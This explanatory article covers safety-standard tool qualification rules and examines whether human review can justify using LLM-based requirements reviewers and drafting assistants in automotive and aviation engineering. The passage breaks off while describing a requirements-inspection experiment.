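# Human review as a safety assumption for AI-assisted engineering tools

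## What is tool qualification, and why does it depend on who checks the output?

Tool qualification is the evidence that engineers can trust a software tool for a stated use in developing a safety-related product, such as a car's braking system, an aircraft's flight controls or a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. A tool's errors can end up in the product even though the tool itself normally doesn't, so the safety standards of most industries contain rules on which tools need such evidence and how much. Tool classification comes before any qualification work and determines how much qualification a tool needs for the use in question, which is quite often none.

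A compiler, the classic example of such a tool, translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor runs. A test tool runs the finished code on chosen inputs, compares the results with the expected ones and reports which tests passed. An AI drafting assistant, a newer kind of tool, generates a first draft of a document or a piece of code from a written request, and the engineer edits it. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a paper on certifying car electronics, proposes using such an assistant for failure analyses, which are tables where engineers list how each component can fail and whether the system would detect the failure.

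A tool can put an error into the product or fail to find one that is already there. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) illustrates the difference with a compiler, which can introduce a defect, and a checker for MISRA C (a set of rules for writing C safely), which can only miss one. In real tool chains, the same tool can do both. *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues) describes a compiler that builds both the product code and the small program that tests it. If a compiler defect corrupts the product code, the test will very likely expose it, because the results will differ from the reference values. If the defect corrupts the test program instead, a fault in the product may go undetected. An AI assistant can make both kinds of error in a single document, since a draft hazard analysis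 may contain a false statement and also omit a hazard it should have listed.

### The automotive procedure

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Most contracts with electronics suppliers call for it, though it is not a law, according to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association. Clause 11 of Part 8 covers confidence in software tools. The published edition dates from 2018, and ISO closed comments on the second working draft of its successor in March 2026.

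Under clause 11, engineers classify each use of a tool rather than the tool itself. They record the tool's version, configuration, purpose and operating environment, along with the product's highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. They then give that use of the tool two ratings.

Tool impact (TI) is the possibility that a tool malfunction introduces an error into a safety-related item or fails to detect one. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch turn each of these possibilities into a yes/no question. If both answers are no, the tool is classified as TI1. Otherwise, it is TI2. In their example, even an ordinary Zip program is TI2, because engineers use it to pack the product's files for release and it might corrupt one of them.

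Tool error detection (TD) is the confidence that a measure will prevent the malfunction or catch the wrong output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and all other cases give TD3. The measure may be a feature of the tool or a later step in the project. For example, engineers can check the Zip program's output by unpacking the archive and comparing its contents with the original files.

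The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL). There are two levels of impact, three of detection and three of confidence, and the full mapping is short:

| | TD1: high confidence in detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: no possible impact** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: impact possible** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools rated TCL2 or TCL3 need qualification, while tools rated TCL1 do not. Most tools are TI2, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out, so the TD column alone usually determines the TCL.

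The names of the levels are confusing because sources explain them in opposite ways. Bagnara glosses TCL1 as "low confidence" and TCL3 as "high", and Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* reverses them, although both use the same table. Bagnara means the confidence that the project requires of the tool, which is low when other steps will catch the tool's mistakes, while Siemens means the confidence that the project already has in it. On either reading, it makes no sense for a vendor to advertise that a tool has "achieved" TCL1, because the level describes how a particular project uses the tool.

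For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, the standard offers four qualification methods, which Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, describes roughly as follows:

- **Increased confidence from use:** the tool has a record of use for the same purpose, in comparable conditions and under similar constraints.
- **Evaluation of the tool development process:** an assessment against a suitable standard shows that the supplier developed the tool properly.
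- **Validation of the software tool:** tests show that the potential errors either do not occur or will come to light.
- **Development in accordance with a safety standard:** the supplier built the tool itself to a standard such as ISO 26262 or IEC 61508.

According to Bagnara's summary of the standard, validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard are highly recommended for a TCL3 tool on an ASIL C or D product, while the other two methods are only recommended.

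### Checking instead of qualifying

A project team with a TCL3 tool can qualify it, or leave it unchanged and add a check that moves the use from TD3 to TD1 and so from TCL3 to TCL1. ZVEI gives the example of a program that generates C code from a design model. With no check on the code, the use is TCL3. With full verification by tests, reviews and static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it), it is TCL1. It is also TCL1 if a dedicated checker program checks the code, or if engineers compare the code with the output of a second code generator. Human review is only one part of the full verification, alongside tests and analysis. Bagnara describes a case closer to pure human review, in which the qualification requirements on a compiler can soften or disappear if people manually verify the machine-level code it produces.

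Adding checks tends to take less work than qualifying a tool. Slotosch and colleagues applied the 2011 edition of the standard to a working automotive tool chain of 37 tools with 136 distinct uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. After the team added checks and restrictions, ten of those dropped to TCL1 and one stayed at TCL2. Most of the additions were what the paper calls "quick wins", such as having a user read a log file to confirm that the compiler had run with the right options. The analysis took an average of two days per tool, compared with an assumed ten days to qualify one. That saving came only from the lower classifications, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the new checks caught. Most of its authors worked for Validas, the company behind the analysis software.

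The classification is also only as reliable as the TD rating. The three TD definitions set no numerical threshold, so a project can claim TD1 without showing that a check finds, say, 90% of errors. Siemens calls the rating subjective and doubts that a vendor of chip-design tools could easily justify TD1 without substantial evidence. ZVEI adds that a later change to the process can invalidate the justification. For example, if a project drops a redundant tool that served as the check, the TCL1 rating may no longer hold.

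### Aviation and general industry

Aviation software follows DO-178C, with a companion document, DO-330, on tools. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts both as one means of showing compliance, though not the only one. The rule on tools is more direct than the automotive table. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, spells out the consequences:

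- A tool that plays no part in showing compliance with an objective needs no qualification.
- A tool that could introduce an error needs none if the team verifies its output independently of the tool.
- A tool that could only miss an error needs none if the team independently verifies its output, and this has to include confirming the activity that the tool replaced or shortened.
- Every other tool needs qualification.

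A compiler on a typical aircraft project is not qualified, because testing the finished software verifies the compiler's output. A tool that generates source code from diagrams for the most critical software needs qualification at the strictest level, tool qualification level 1, if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. Level 1 has 76 objectives. Most tools that need qualification are verification tools at level 5, which has 14.

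Under DO-178C, a team first asks whether the tool's output will be verified. If it will, the tool does not need to be qualified, so it is not assigned one of the five levels. Slotosch and colleagues write that the DO-178C classification does not depend on whether other steps would detect the tool's errors, which is fair as a description of the levels but not of this earlier question. The railway standard EN 50128, which Bagnara quotes, has a similar provision that a team may show the integrity of a tool's output by the same steps it would apply to work done by hand.

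IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems and the parent of many others, takes a different approach. Its current edition sorts tools by what they produce, as EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification*, sets out:

- **T1** tools generate nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. A text editor is T1, and so is a requirements tool that generates no code.
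- **T2** tools support testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one in the executable software. A static analysis tool is T2.
- **T3** tools generate output that can contribute to the executable code, as a compiler does.

This scheme does not take the reviewer into account. Slotosch and colleagues complain that it rates each tool in isolation and leaves no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool. EL-Sayed finds a gap in its treatment of T1 tools, which need no qualification, risk analysis or mitigation, even where their errors would affect safety. That gap matters more now than when requirements tools only stored what people typed. An AI assistant that drafts requirements and generates no code would seem to count as T1 under the wording of the class, as a text editor does, although a wrong requirement can pass through every later stage of a project.

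The IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the final vote on a third edition, which has new requirements for support tools in an annex. In the draft that EL-Sayed presented, detection does count, and a check on the tool's direct input or output counts for more than a check on derived data. If a tool generates part of a safety function and is directly checked, it needs no minimum qualification at the two lower levels of safety impact. At the two higher levels, it still needs the lowest grade of qualification, while an unchecked tool would need the third or fourth grade. If the published text keeps those rules, checking will reduce the qualification required by less in industry than it does in cars or aircraft.

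### Why language models resist ordinary qualification

The AI drafting assistants run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that generates text, including code, by repeatedly choosing the next small piece to follow the text so far. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, from which it acquires statistical patterns, instead of writing rules for each task. Users then direct it with written instructions. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) stresses that one model can summarise, translate, classify and write code. This generality appeals to engineers but also makes the assistants awkward to qualify.

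LLM products commonly pick at random among the likely continuations, so the same request can produce two different drafts. Users can often reduce the randomness or switch it off, but a slightly different wording of the request may still change the answer, so a test of one wording is weak evidence about another. Aviation practice assumes more consistent tools, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software includes the means of ensuring a tool's determinism among the considerations for a qualification plan. Conventional tools have a mild form of the same problem, since changing one compiler option can leave a code checker analysing the wrong dialect of C, but a compiler has a finite list of options, unlike a request in English.

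Frequent updates also make qualification difficult. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a team reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if the tool version, operating environment and tool requirements are all identical. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the impact and redo the affected parts of the qualification. IEC 61508 also requires teams to qualify each new version. A team can keep the same compiler version for the life of a project, but the provider of an LLM accessed over the internet may replace or withdraw the model. Even with release notes, it is hard to work out which of the model's behaviours have changed.

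Updates also undermine confidence from use. EL-Sayed's calculation for software that runs in a safety product shows how much use such confidence can require. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability of seeing at least one in time *t* is 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the average time to failure. Claiming with 95% confidence that *T* is at least a million hours therefore requires three million hours of running without a failure, about 340 years on one machine. Tool qualification does not require this calculation, and a popular model accumulates hours of use quickly. But the hours would have to come from the same version doing a comparable task, and somebody would have to notice the failures.

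The most basic problem is the lack of a full specification. Validation means testing a tool against a statement of what it should do. A C compiler has one, the published definition of the language, and Bagnara puts a good validation suite for a compiler at tens of thousands of tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, states that engineers can systematically validate deterministic code against strictly defined requirements but cannot do the same with a neural network's statistical inference. The requirements for a drafting assistant are hard even to state. No document lists every correct hazard analysis of a braking system, and two competent engineers would write different analyses.

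A team could still assemble a few hundred sample tasks with agreed answers and measure how often the model gets them right. This would be worth doing, but even a success rate of 98 tasks in 100 would show that the tool makes errors, and validation in Iskande's sense requires evidence that errors do not occur or that something will detect them. The two methods that look at the supplier have a similar problem. An assessor can examine how a company trains and tests its model, but the model's behaviour comes from its training data, without the chain from written requirement to line of code that DO-178C depends on. Technical remedies help somewhat. The RISC-V paper proposes tying its assistant to a structured database of requirements, evidence and ISO clauses, which it presents as a way to reduce hallucination (fluent statements with no basis in fact) rather than eliminate it.

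If the team cannot show that the model is reliable, it can turn to tool error detection and try to show that a later step will catch the errors. Both the automotive and the aviation schemes allow this. For generated code, compilers, analysers and tests can catch many of the errors. A drafted requirement or hazard analysis usually cannot be run, so an engineer has to check it by reading it. The case for using the tool then depends on the review assumption, the premise that a competent person will examine the output and find its safety-relevant errors before anyone uses it. A TD1 rating records the team's confidence in that premise without testing it, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking it themselves.

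## How does a qualification argument count the reviewer as a safety measure?

A team that depends on the review assumption has to defend it in writing when it classifies the tool. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) outlines one such defence, for a tool that uses LLMs to review the software requirements of DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for the computers in cars. Di Miscio and Saracino, both NVIDIA engineers, prepared the slides for a June 2026 workshop in London run by ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical products. The tool comments on requirements that people have written and drafts none, which makes it an easier case than a drafting assistant. The argument for it still depends on what engineers do with its comments.

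### The tool and its eight phases

A software requirements specification (SRS) lists what the software must do. Reviewers have to judge each requirement on its own and against the others, because two requirements that each look sensible can still contradict each other. A set of *n* requirements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5,000 requirements form about 12.5 million pairs. Di Miscio and Saracino describe thousands of documents and other work products, with tens of millions of pairs that would take tens of thousands of engineering days to review by hand. They conclude that automation is "a compliance necessity, not a luxury".

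The DCCC-SRS tool is named for the four things it checks: decomposition (how a requirement breaks down into smaller ones), correctness, completeness and consistency. It runs in eight phases, each labeled by how predictable it is. A deterministic phase always gives the same output for the same input.

| Phase | What happens | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service starts and loads its configuration | Deterministic |
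| 2 | It receives a review request and validates it | Deterministic |
| 3 | It retrieves the input from a knowledge base, the store of project data | Deterministic |
| 4 | It prepares text for a vector store, a database that finds passages of similar meaning | Hybrid |
| 5 | It combines the input data | Hybrid |
| 6 | Specialised agents, LLMs with set tasks, analyse the requirements in several stages | LLM-dominated |
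| 7 | It writes the results in a fixed format and stores them | Deterministic |
| 8 | It passes the results and review records to an analytics database | Deterministic |

This division lets the team cover the five deterministic phases with ordinary software tests and concentrate on the other three. The two hybrid phases matter more than their place in the table suggests, because if the vector store search fails to find a requirement that contradicts the one under review, the model never receives that requirement and cannot report the contradiction. The engineer would see the same result as if the model had read both requirements and missed the conflict.

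The presenters describe the arrangement as deterministic governance around a non-deterministic model. This helps with keeping records and reproducing the conditions of a review, but it has little bearing on whether the model's verdict is right. A tool could overlook the same contradiction on every run and still be repeatable. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on assurance for engineering work that involves AI, states that repeatable output is not validation and that validation evidence is not by itself a formal qualification.

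### From four risks to TCL1

Di Miscio and Saracino then list four errors that could get from the tool into the engineers' work. A false positive here means that the tool flags a requirement that has nothing wrong with it, and a false negative means that it misses a defect.

| Risk | Phase | Possible consequences | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: malformed input from the knowledge base | 3 | False or missing findings, unintelligible content, wasted effort | Prevention involving the user and by the input tool; detection in DCCC-SRS |
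| R2: malformed output in the analytics database | 8 | Flipped flags, a corrupted results file, an aborted review | Prevention involving the user and at the database interface; detection in the database tool |
| R3: false positives | 6 | An engineer misinterprets a finding; rework, possible safety impact | Mitigation in the tool; workflow guardrails; detection by downstream activities |
| R4: false negatives | 6 | The tool masks a requirement error, which surfaces late; rework, safety impact | Mitigation in the tool; workflow guardrails; detection by downstream activities |

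The defences against R1 and R2 are mostly conventional. A program can check that a record has all its fields and that a file is intact, and stop if either check fails. R2 is harder to defend against when a flag flips from "defect" to "no defect" in an otherwise valid record. The presenters expect bad output to force the user to abort the review, which is plausible for a corrupted file, but a record with a flipped flag would look normal and give the user no reason to abort.

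R3 (false positives) and R4 (false negatives) have identical defences, although they present the engineer with very different problems. A false positive gives the engineer a specific claim about a specific requirement to check, while a false negative gives them nothing to check. Detection by downstream activities is also a rather weak defence against R4, because the slides count late discovery as the danger that all phases of the product lifecycle share. Downstream detection may prevent the accident, but only after the delay that the tool was supposed to remove.

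The presenters rate the tool TI2 because it can influence safety-related requirements or mask errors in them. They rate detection TD1, meaning high confidence, based on four measures together: mitigation in the tool's design, detection of input and output errors, guardrails in the workflow, and detection by downstream activities. TI2 with TD1 gives TCL1, so the tool needs no qualification.

This result depends on two restrictions. First, the AI stages cannot modify the SRS, so every change to a requirement goes through a person. Second, the tool's findings can only support other evidence that the SRS is adequate, and nobody may use them as the sole evidence. The presenters word the permitted claim as "Requirements quality validated through human review augmented by DCCC-SRS automated analysis."

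In that sentence, the human review validates the requirements and the AI adds to it. The reviewer is therefore part of the safety argument in the way a redundant sensor would be, as a component with some probability of failing. But the slides contain no detection rate for the tool, the engineers, or the two together, and TD1 doesn't require one.

The presenters' slide also gives TCL1 only as the "expected" assessment, and they report no confirmation by an outside assessor. NVIDIA holds an ASIL D certificate from the testing organisation TÜV SÜD for DriveOS 6.0 and for its automotive development process, but this is not an approval of the AI reviewer.

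### TCL1 as an instruction to check

Validas, a tool qualification company, says that TCL1 "is not 'better'" and paraphrases it as an instruction not to trust the tool and to check its output. A team that chooses TCL1 commits to checking the output manually or by some other means.

The rating describes one project's use of the tool, so it does not carry over to other projects. A qualification does not carry over either. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), an academic paper on modelling software, ties a qualification to one specific application and gives the user full responsibility for it. If a second carmaker installed an exact copy of DCCC-SRS and its engineers closed each review as soon as the tool stopped reporting findings, the correct rating for that use could be TCL3.

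Checking a tool's outputs can take more time than qualifying the tool. Reading a compiler's log file takes a minute, and Slotosch and colleagues found many checks of that sort when they moved tools down to TCL1. Reading generated or reviewed text takes longer, and someone has to do it for every output. Suppose that qualifying a tool takes ten working days, as they assumed, and that checking one output takes 15 minutes. After 320 outputs, the team has spent as much time on checks as it would have spent on qualification. Validas notes more generally that TCL1 can cost more than qualification where detection means manual review. With an LLM, qualification may not be possible, because the team has no obvious way to qualify the model, so the team will always be tempted to keep the TCL1 rating and do less of the checking.

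The tension is sharper for verification tools. Validas expects tools that train AI models often to be TCL1, since later checks will catch a badly trained model, but expects tools that verify the models to need TCL3 and full qualification, since their errors can hide real defects. An AI tool that reviews requirements is also a verification tool, and it can stay at TCL1 only because of the rule that nobody relies on it alone. A careful human review would satisfy this rule, but skimming the tool's report and signing it would also satisfy it on paper, because the rule excludes only "sole" reliance.

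### The premises behind the rating

The TD1 rating packs several claims about people and process into one grade. Written out separately, the review assumption looks like this:

1. A person reviews every output before anyone uses it.
2. That person is competent to judge it.
3. The errors are visible in the material that the reviewer sees.
4. The reviewer judges independently of the tool.
5. The reviewer has enough time.
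6. Later checks catch the errors that the reviewer misses.

A team doesn't need all six premises to hold perfectly. Strong later checks can make up for a hurried review, for example. But a team that has never separated the premises won't know which ones it relies on, or notice when one stops being true. Di Miscio and Saracino do not list the premises in this form, and their slides support some much better than others.

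**Every output gets a review.** This premise has the best evidence of the six because it is built into the design. The model cannot edit a requirement, and the presenters' rule is that the AI grades and the human decides, so a finding cannot change the specification unless an engineer acts on it. However, "no defect found" is also an output, and for a decent specification it will be by far the most common one. The slides do not say whether an engineer also reads the requirements that the tool has passed. If engineers read only the flagged ones, the premise is false for most of the tool's outputs.

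**The reviewer is competent.** The presenters ask for clear ownership of the work in place of what they call "ad-hoc prompt culture", but they state no training or experience that the reviewing engineer must have. People who already review requirements for an ASIL D product presumably know the subject. They may not know how to judge the tool's comments, which is a slightly different skill because a language model can give a fluent justification for a wrong verdict. The premise is therefore unsupported, though not implausible.

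**The errors are visible.** This holds for false positives and fails for false negatives, and the presenters plainly see the difference, because they tune the tool to favour one over the other. The two relevant measures are recall, the share of real defects that the tool flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real defects:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

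precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Asking the model to flag more cases usually raises recall and lowers precision. The presenters choose high recall because they consider an unseen defect worse than a needless second look. In a hypothetical specification with 200 defects, a tool with 95% recall and 40% precision raises 475 flags, of which 190 are real and 285 are false alarms. Even if the engineer judges every flag correctly, the ten defects the tool missed will remain. Higher recall reduces the number of missed defects but does not help the engineer find the ones that are left.

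To know how large the remainder is, the team would need to measure recall, which is difficult. The presenters propose a "golden" data set of examples with agreed answers and several layers of scoring, including ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share, and BERT, a language model that can compare texts by meaning. They warn that traditional metrics mis-score safety-critical nuances. For example, "the valve shall open within 50 milliseconds" and "the valve shall not open within 50 milliseconds" share almost every word but have opposite meanings. The plan is sensible, but the slides include no results from it.

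The argument assumes that the human reviewer judges independently, but the presentation comes close to contradicting this. It lists the risks of AI reviewers as automation bias, complacency caused by false negatives, and overconfidence. Elsewhere it defends choosing an AI reviewer over a generator because the risk is then limited to overconfidence. That is a fair comparison between the two kinds of tool, but overconfident engineers stop checking independently. The presentation proposes "workflow guardrails" as a defence. The slides do not specify what these would do about bias, such as whether engineers would record their own view of a requirement before seeing the tool's verdict. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* makes the related point that a record of human acceptance doesn't establish that the accepted item is correct. A database of approvals would look the same whether the engineers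 had thought about each finding or agreed with all of them out of habit.

**There is enough time.** The presenters' own figures count against this premise, at least for a complete manual review. They allow tens of thousands of days for tens of millions of pairs, which is roughly a thousand pairs a day, or about half a minute per pair in an eight-hour day. That is already a fast review, and the presenters reject it as impossible, though their figures are only orders of magnitude and the true time per pair could be several times higher or lower. The tool reduces the load by passing on only its findings, but the load could still be large. If it compared 20 million pairs and raised a false alarm on one in a thousand, engineers would have 20,000 false alarms to examine, which at five minutes each would take about 208 eight-hour days. The preference for high recall adds to the load, because catching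 more real problems usually means accepting more false alarms. The presenters list several ways to reduce false alarms, including taking a vote among several models, but don't estimate how many would remain.

The argument also relies on later checks to catch errors the reviewer misses. The slides list "downstream activities" as a defence against both R3 and R4 and again in the justification for TD1, but they don't name any. Testing is the obvious candidate, but engineers commonly write tests from the requirements, and a test written from a wrong requirement will pass when the software does the wrong thing. How much a later check adds depends on which errors it can find that the reviewer could not, so we can only judge this by looking at particular checks.

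So the presentation supports one premise by design, for part of the output, and mostly asserts the others. This is perhaps to be expected from slides, and NVIDIA's full classification report may well contain more. Another version of the argument needs much weaker premises. It assumes that engineers review every requirement as thoroughly as they did before the tool existed, and that the tool then compares the millions of pairs that nobody ever had time to compare. Any real defect it flags is then a gain. Its false negatives do no harm relative to the old process, because those defects would have slipped through anyway, so TD1 hardly matters. The remaining risk is R3, the chance that a false alarm leads someone to "fix" a correct requirement.

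This version works only if the engineers don't change their behaviour. The presenters justify the tool by saying that manual review alone cannot keep up, and a manager who accepts this will probably want the tool to save some of the manual work. Once engineers skip manual review where the tool has flagged nothing, its false negatives do count.

### Reviewing human work and generating new work

Di Miscio and Saracino's first principle concerns the order of adoption, with AI entering the process "as Reviewer, not Creator". The order matters if the engineer stops paying attention and accepts whatever the tool proposes. When the tool reviews and cannot edit, this inattention removes an extra layer of checking, but the specification remains what people wrote, apart from any changes the engineer makes in response to false alarms. When the tool writes the specification, the engineer is the only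 check before the later ones, so inattention leaves all of the model's errors in place until then.

The two tools also require different work from an attentive engineer. Someone who writes a requirement has to think about the function, its limits and what could go wrong, so they already have an opinion when the AI comments, and the comment can prompt them to look again. Someone who receives a generated requirement may not have worked through the problem, and has to reconstruct the reasoning from a finished sentence that may read very well. The premises about visible errors and independent judgement are therefore harder to satisfy for a generator, and hardest when a requirement is missing, because the draft contains nothing to object to.

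The difference between an AI reviewer and a generator is one of degree, though, and both are TI2. An AI reviewer can introduce an error indirectly if an engineer accepts a bad change it suggests. A generator would be closer to a reviewer if its users wrote their own version first and compared the two. The DO-178C rule that a team must confirm any activity the tool replaced or shortened works quite well here. An AI reviewer that replaces nothing is easy to defend, but if it replaces half of a manual review, the team must account for that half.

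The presenters plan to add generators eventually. They would put them behind deterministic wrappers, use the existing AI reviewers to check their output, and have a person oversee both, which they call "Human-over-AI-over-AI". They write that "Creation is earned after review becomes boringly reliable." That seems the right order, but the slides give no threshold for "boringly reliable". The new arrangement would also need a new argument, because the TCL1 case for the reviewer depends on people both writing and reviewing the requirements. Once a model writes them, the AI reviewer takes over part of a job that the original argument reserved for humans, and the restriction against using it as the sole evidence becomes much harder to follow in practice.

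### What the AI safety standards add

The ISO 26262 steps that NVIDIA followed make no special provision for a tool of this kind. In the newer standards work on AI, the main published document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces without changes. The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It then gives an example of a two-axis classification.

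The first axis is the usage level. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside the safety-related system. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development, and would therefore cover an AI reviewer or drafting assistant. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that cannot affect it at all. The second axis is the technology class:

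- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards do not fully cover the technology, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- **Class III:** no known set of properties and methods achieves enough risk reduction.

Deep learning models, which include LLMs, are more likely to fall into Class II or III. At level B1 or B2, the classification calls for an appropriate set of requirements for Class II, drawn from existing risk reduction concepts and further measures, but offers no solution for Class III. The technical report doesn't settle which class an LLM-based development tool belongs to, or whether a human reviewer counts as one of the additional methods that would place it in Class II.

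The distinction between B1 and B2 is of limited help here, because neither definition mentions whether a person checks the AI's output. B1 applies where "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible", and B2 where it is not. Read literally, this refers to the function under development, such as automatic braking, rather than to how much freedom the tool has. An AI that writes the requirements for a braking function would then have the same usage level as an AI that comments on them. Validas explains the levels differently, with B1 for AI that influences code or tests and B2 for AI that assists engineers. That would conveniently separate generators from reviewers, but it is not how the levels are defined.

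NVIDIA's slides also give the reviewer an "AI Tool Usage" rating of AI-TU1 because its effect on safety is indirect. Di Miscio and Saracino give no source for this scale, which isn't one of the usage levels in TR 5469. The step from TI2 and TD1 to TCL1 doesn't use the rating, only the ordinary ISO 26262 table.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title as TR 5469, is now in preparation in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO and IEC registered the project for the requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, in May 2024. The scope statement in *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The corresponding line in TR 5469 mentions only design and development, so the new wording more clearly includes AI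 reviewers. Part 1 is meant to be used with the existing functional safety standards and would not replace a classification under ISO 26262.

The part of the draft most relevant to engineering tools is an annex. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from the same London workshop, refers to it as "Appendix C about AI Tool Classification and Qualification". The slides do not describe its contents or specify which of the three parts it belongs to. They attribute the draft to an ISO working group called WG-14, whereas BSI, the British standards body, attributes the series to a joint group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety. BSI's account is probably more reliable, since it describes the committees in detail.

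The draft is not finished. In June 2026 ISO listed all three parts as committee drafts at stage 30.60, the close of a voting and comment period. For ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, that period closed on 11 April 2026. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026), a notice for a webinar by a voting member of the joint working group, says the content may still change. It lists four of the draft's concepts by abbreviation (SWTC, AUL, AISC and AIP) but not AI-TU. A team classifying an AI tool today therefore cannot treat the annex as settled, or assume that it will give human review as much credit as a TD1 rating does.

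At the workshop, Charrier (2026) asked in *AI-Based Tooling* whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement. Charrier, who works for Wind River, a supplier of operating systems for embedded computers, pointed to the tool's probabilistic results, the difficulty of estimating its false positives and false negatives, and the open question of how it was trained. He concluded that "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". This is hard to dispute as a reading of the rules. But it requires a human because the tool's error rates are unknown, so the team needs to know the human reviewer's error rates.

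## How many errors do reviewers find, and how long does it take?

The number of errors that survive a review depends on three quantities:

errors left = statements × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rate is the share of the tool's statements that are wrong. A team can count the statements, but it has to estimate the error rate and the detection rate for its own tool, task and reviewers. It also needs to know how long the review takes, because a safety argument can't rely on a detection rate that reviewers don't have time to achieve.

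### How often generated safety work is wrong

Hazard analysis is a good test case because nobody can run one to see whether it works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, looks for causes of accidents in how a system is controlled as well as in broken parts. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw a diagram of what controls what. They use the diagram to identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause a hazard because they are missing, unwanted, badly timed or of the wrong duration. They then write loss scenarios that explain how these actions and hazards could occur.

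The lists grow quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel braking system from the public STPA handbook and asked it for 50 of each. People familiar with the method then graded the results:

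| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe control actions** | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| **Loss scenarios** | 49 | 1 | 0 |

This is a clear improvement on two earlier evaluations cited in the paper, in which at most about half of the generated results were correct. But the samples are small. Five errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 22%, at 95% confidence. Zero errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. Another limitation, according to the paper, is that GPT-4o's training data may have included the handbook.

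A bigger doubt is whether the grading was too lenient. The hazards listed in the request included some that the handbook uses as examples for other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 led to such hazards. Although the analysis was of aircraft brakes, the graders marked all 22 as correct and useful, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these grades by arguing that a loss scenario need not involve a particular control action, but their definition of an incorrect scenario includes one unrelated to the system or its environment. An engineer responsible for the brakes might well reject all 22, which would raise the error rate from zero to 44%.

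The same paper also has an example of the opposite problem, incomplete reference answers. GPT-4o had to decide whether the hazard leads to the loss in 75 hazard-loss pairs from the handbook. It found every link that the handbook lists, but for a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook. Several of these turned out to be reasonable links that the handbook had left out. The error rate for this kind of work therefore depends a good deal on who grades the output and what they compare it with.

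*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compares systems engineering documents generated by three LLMs with documents written by experts. By an automatic measure of textual similarity, the generated documents can come close to the experts' work. But a manual comparison found that even the best generated set defined requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and tended to specify too much. The comparison gives no error rate, but it suggests that such errors are hard for reviewers to spot, since a braking requirement with an invented limit of 50 milliseconds reads just like one whose limit was calculated.

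GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but engineers still can't assume they would make none. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the car industry's engineering society, Thomas and Wagner (2026) expect LLM tools to make safety-critical work substantially more efficient but describe the tools as still prone to errors.

### What an inspection experiment measured

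Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested people who inspect requirements with AI help, much as NVIDIA's reviewers do. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering students at the University of Florence each inspected two specifications for simple video games, one with ChatGPT and one without, a week apart. Half started with ChatGPT. The specifications contained known "smells", which are signs of possible trouble such as a vague pronoun, a weak verb like "may", or a number that contradicts another requirement. One had 21 smells in 40 requirements, and the other had 19 in 39.

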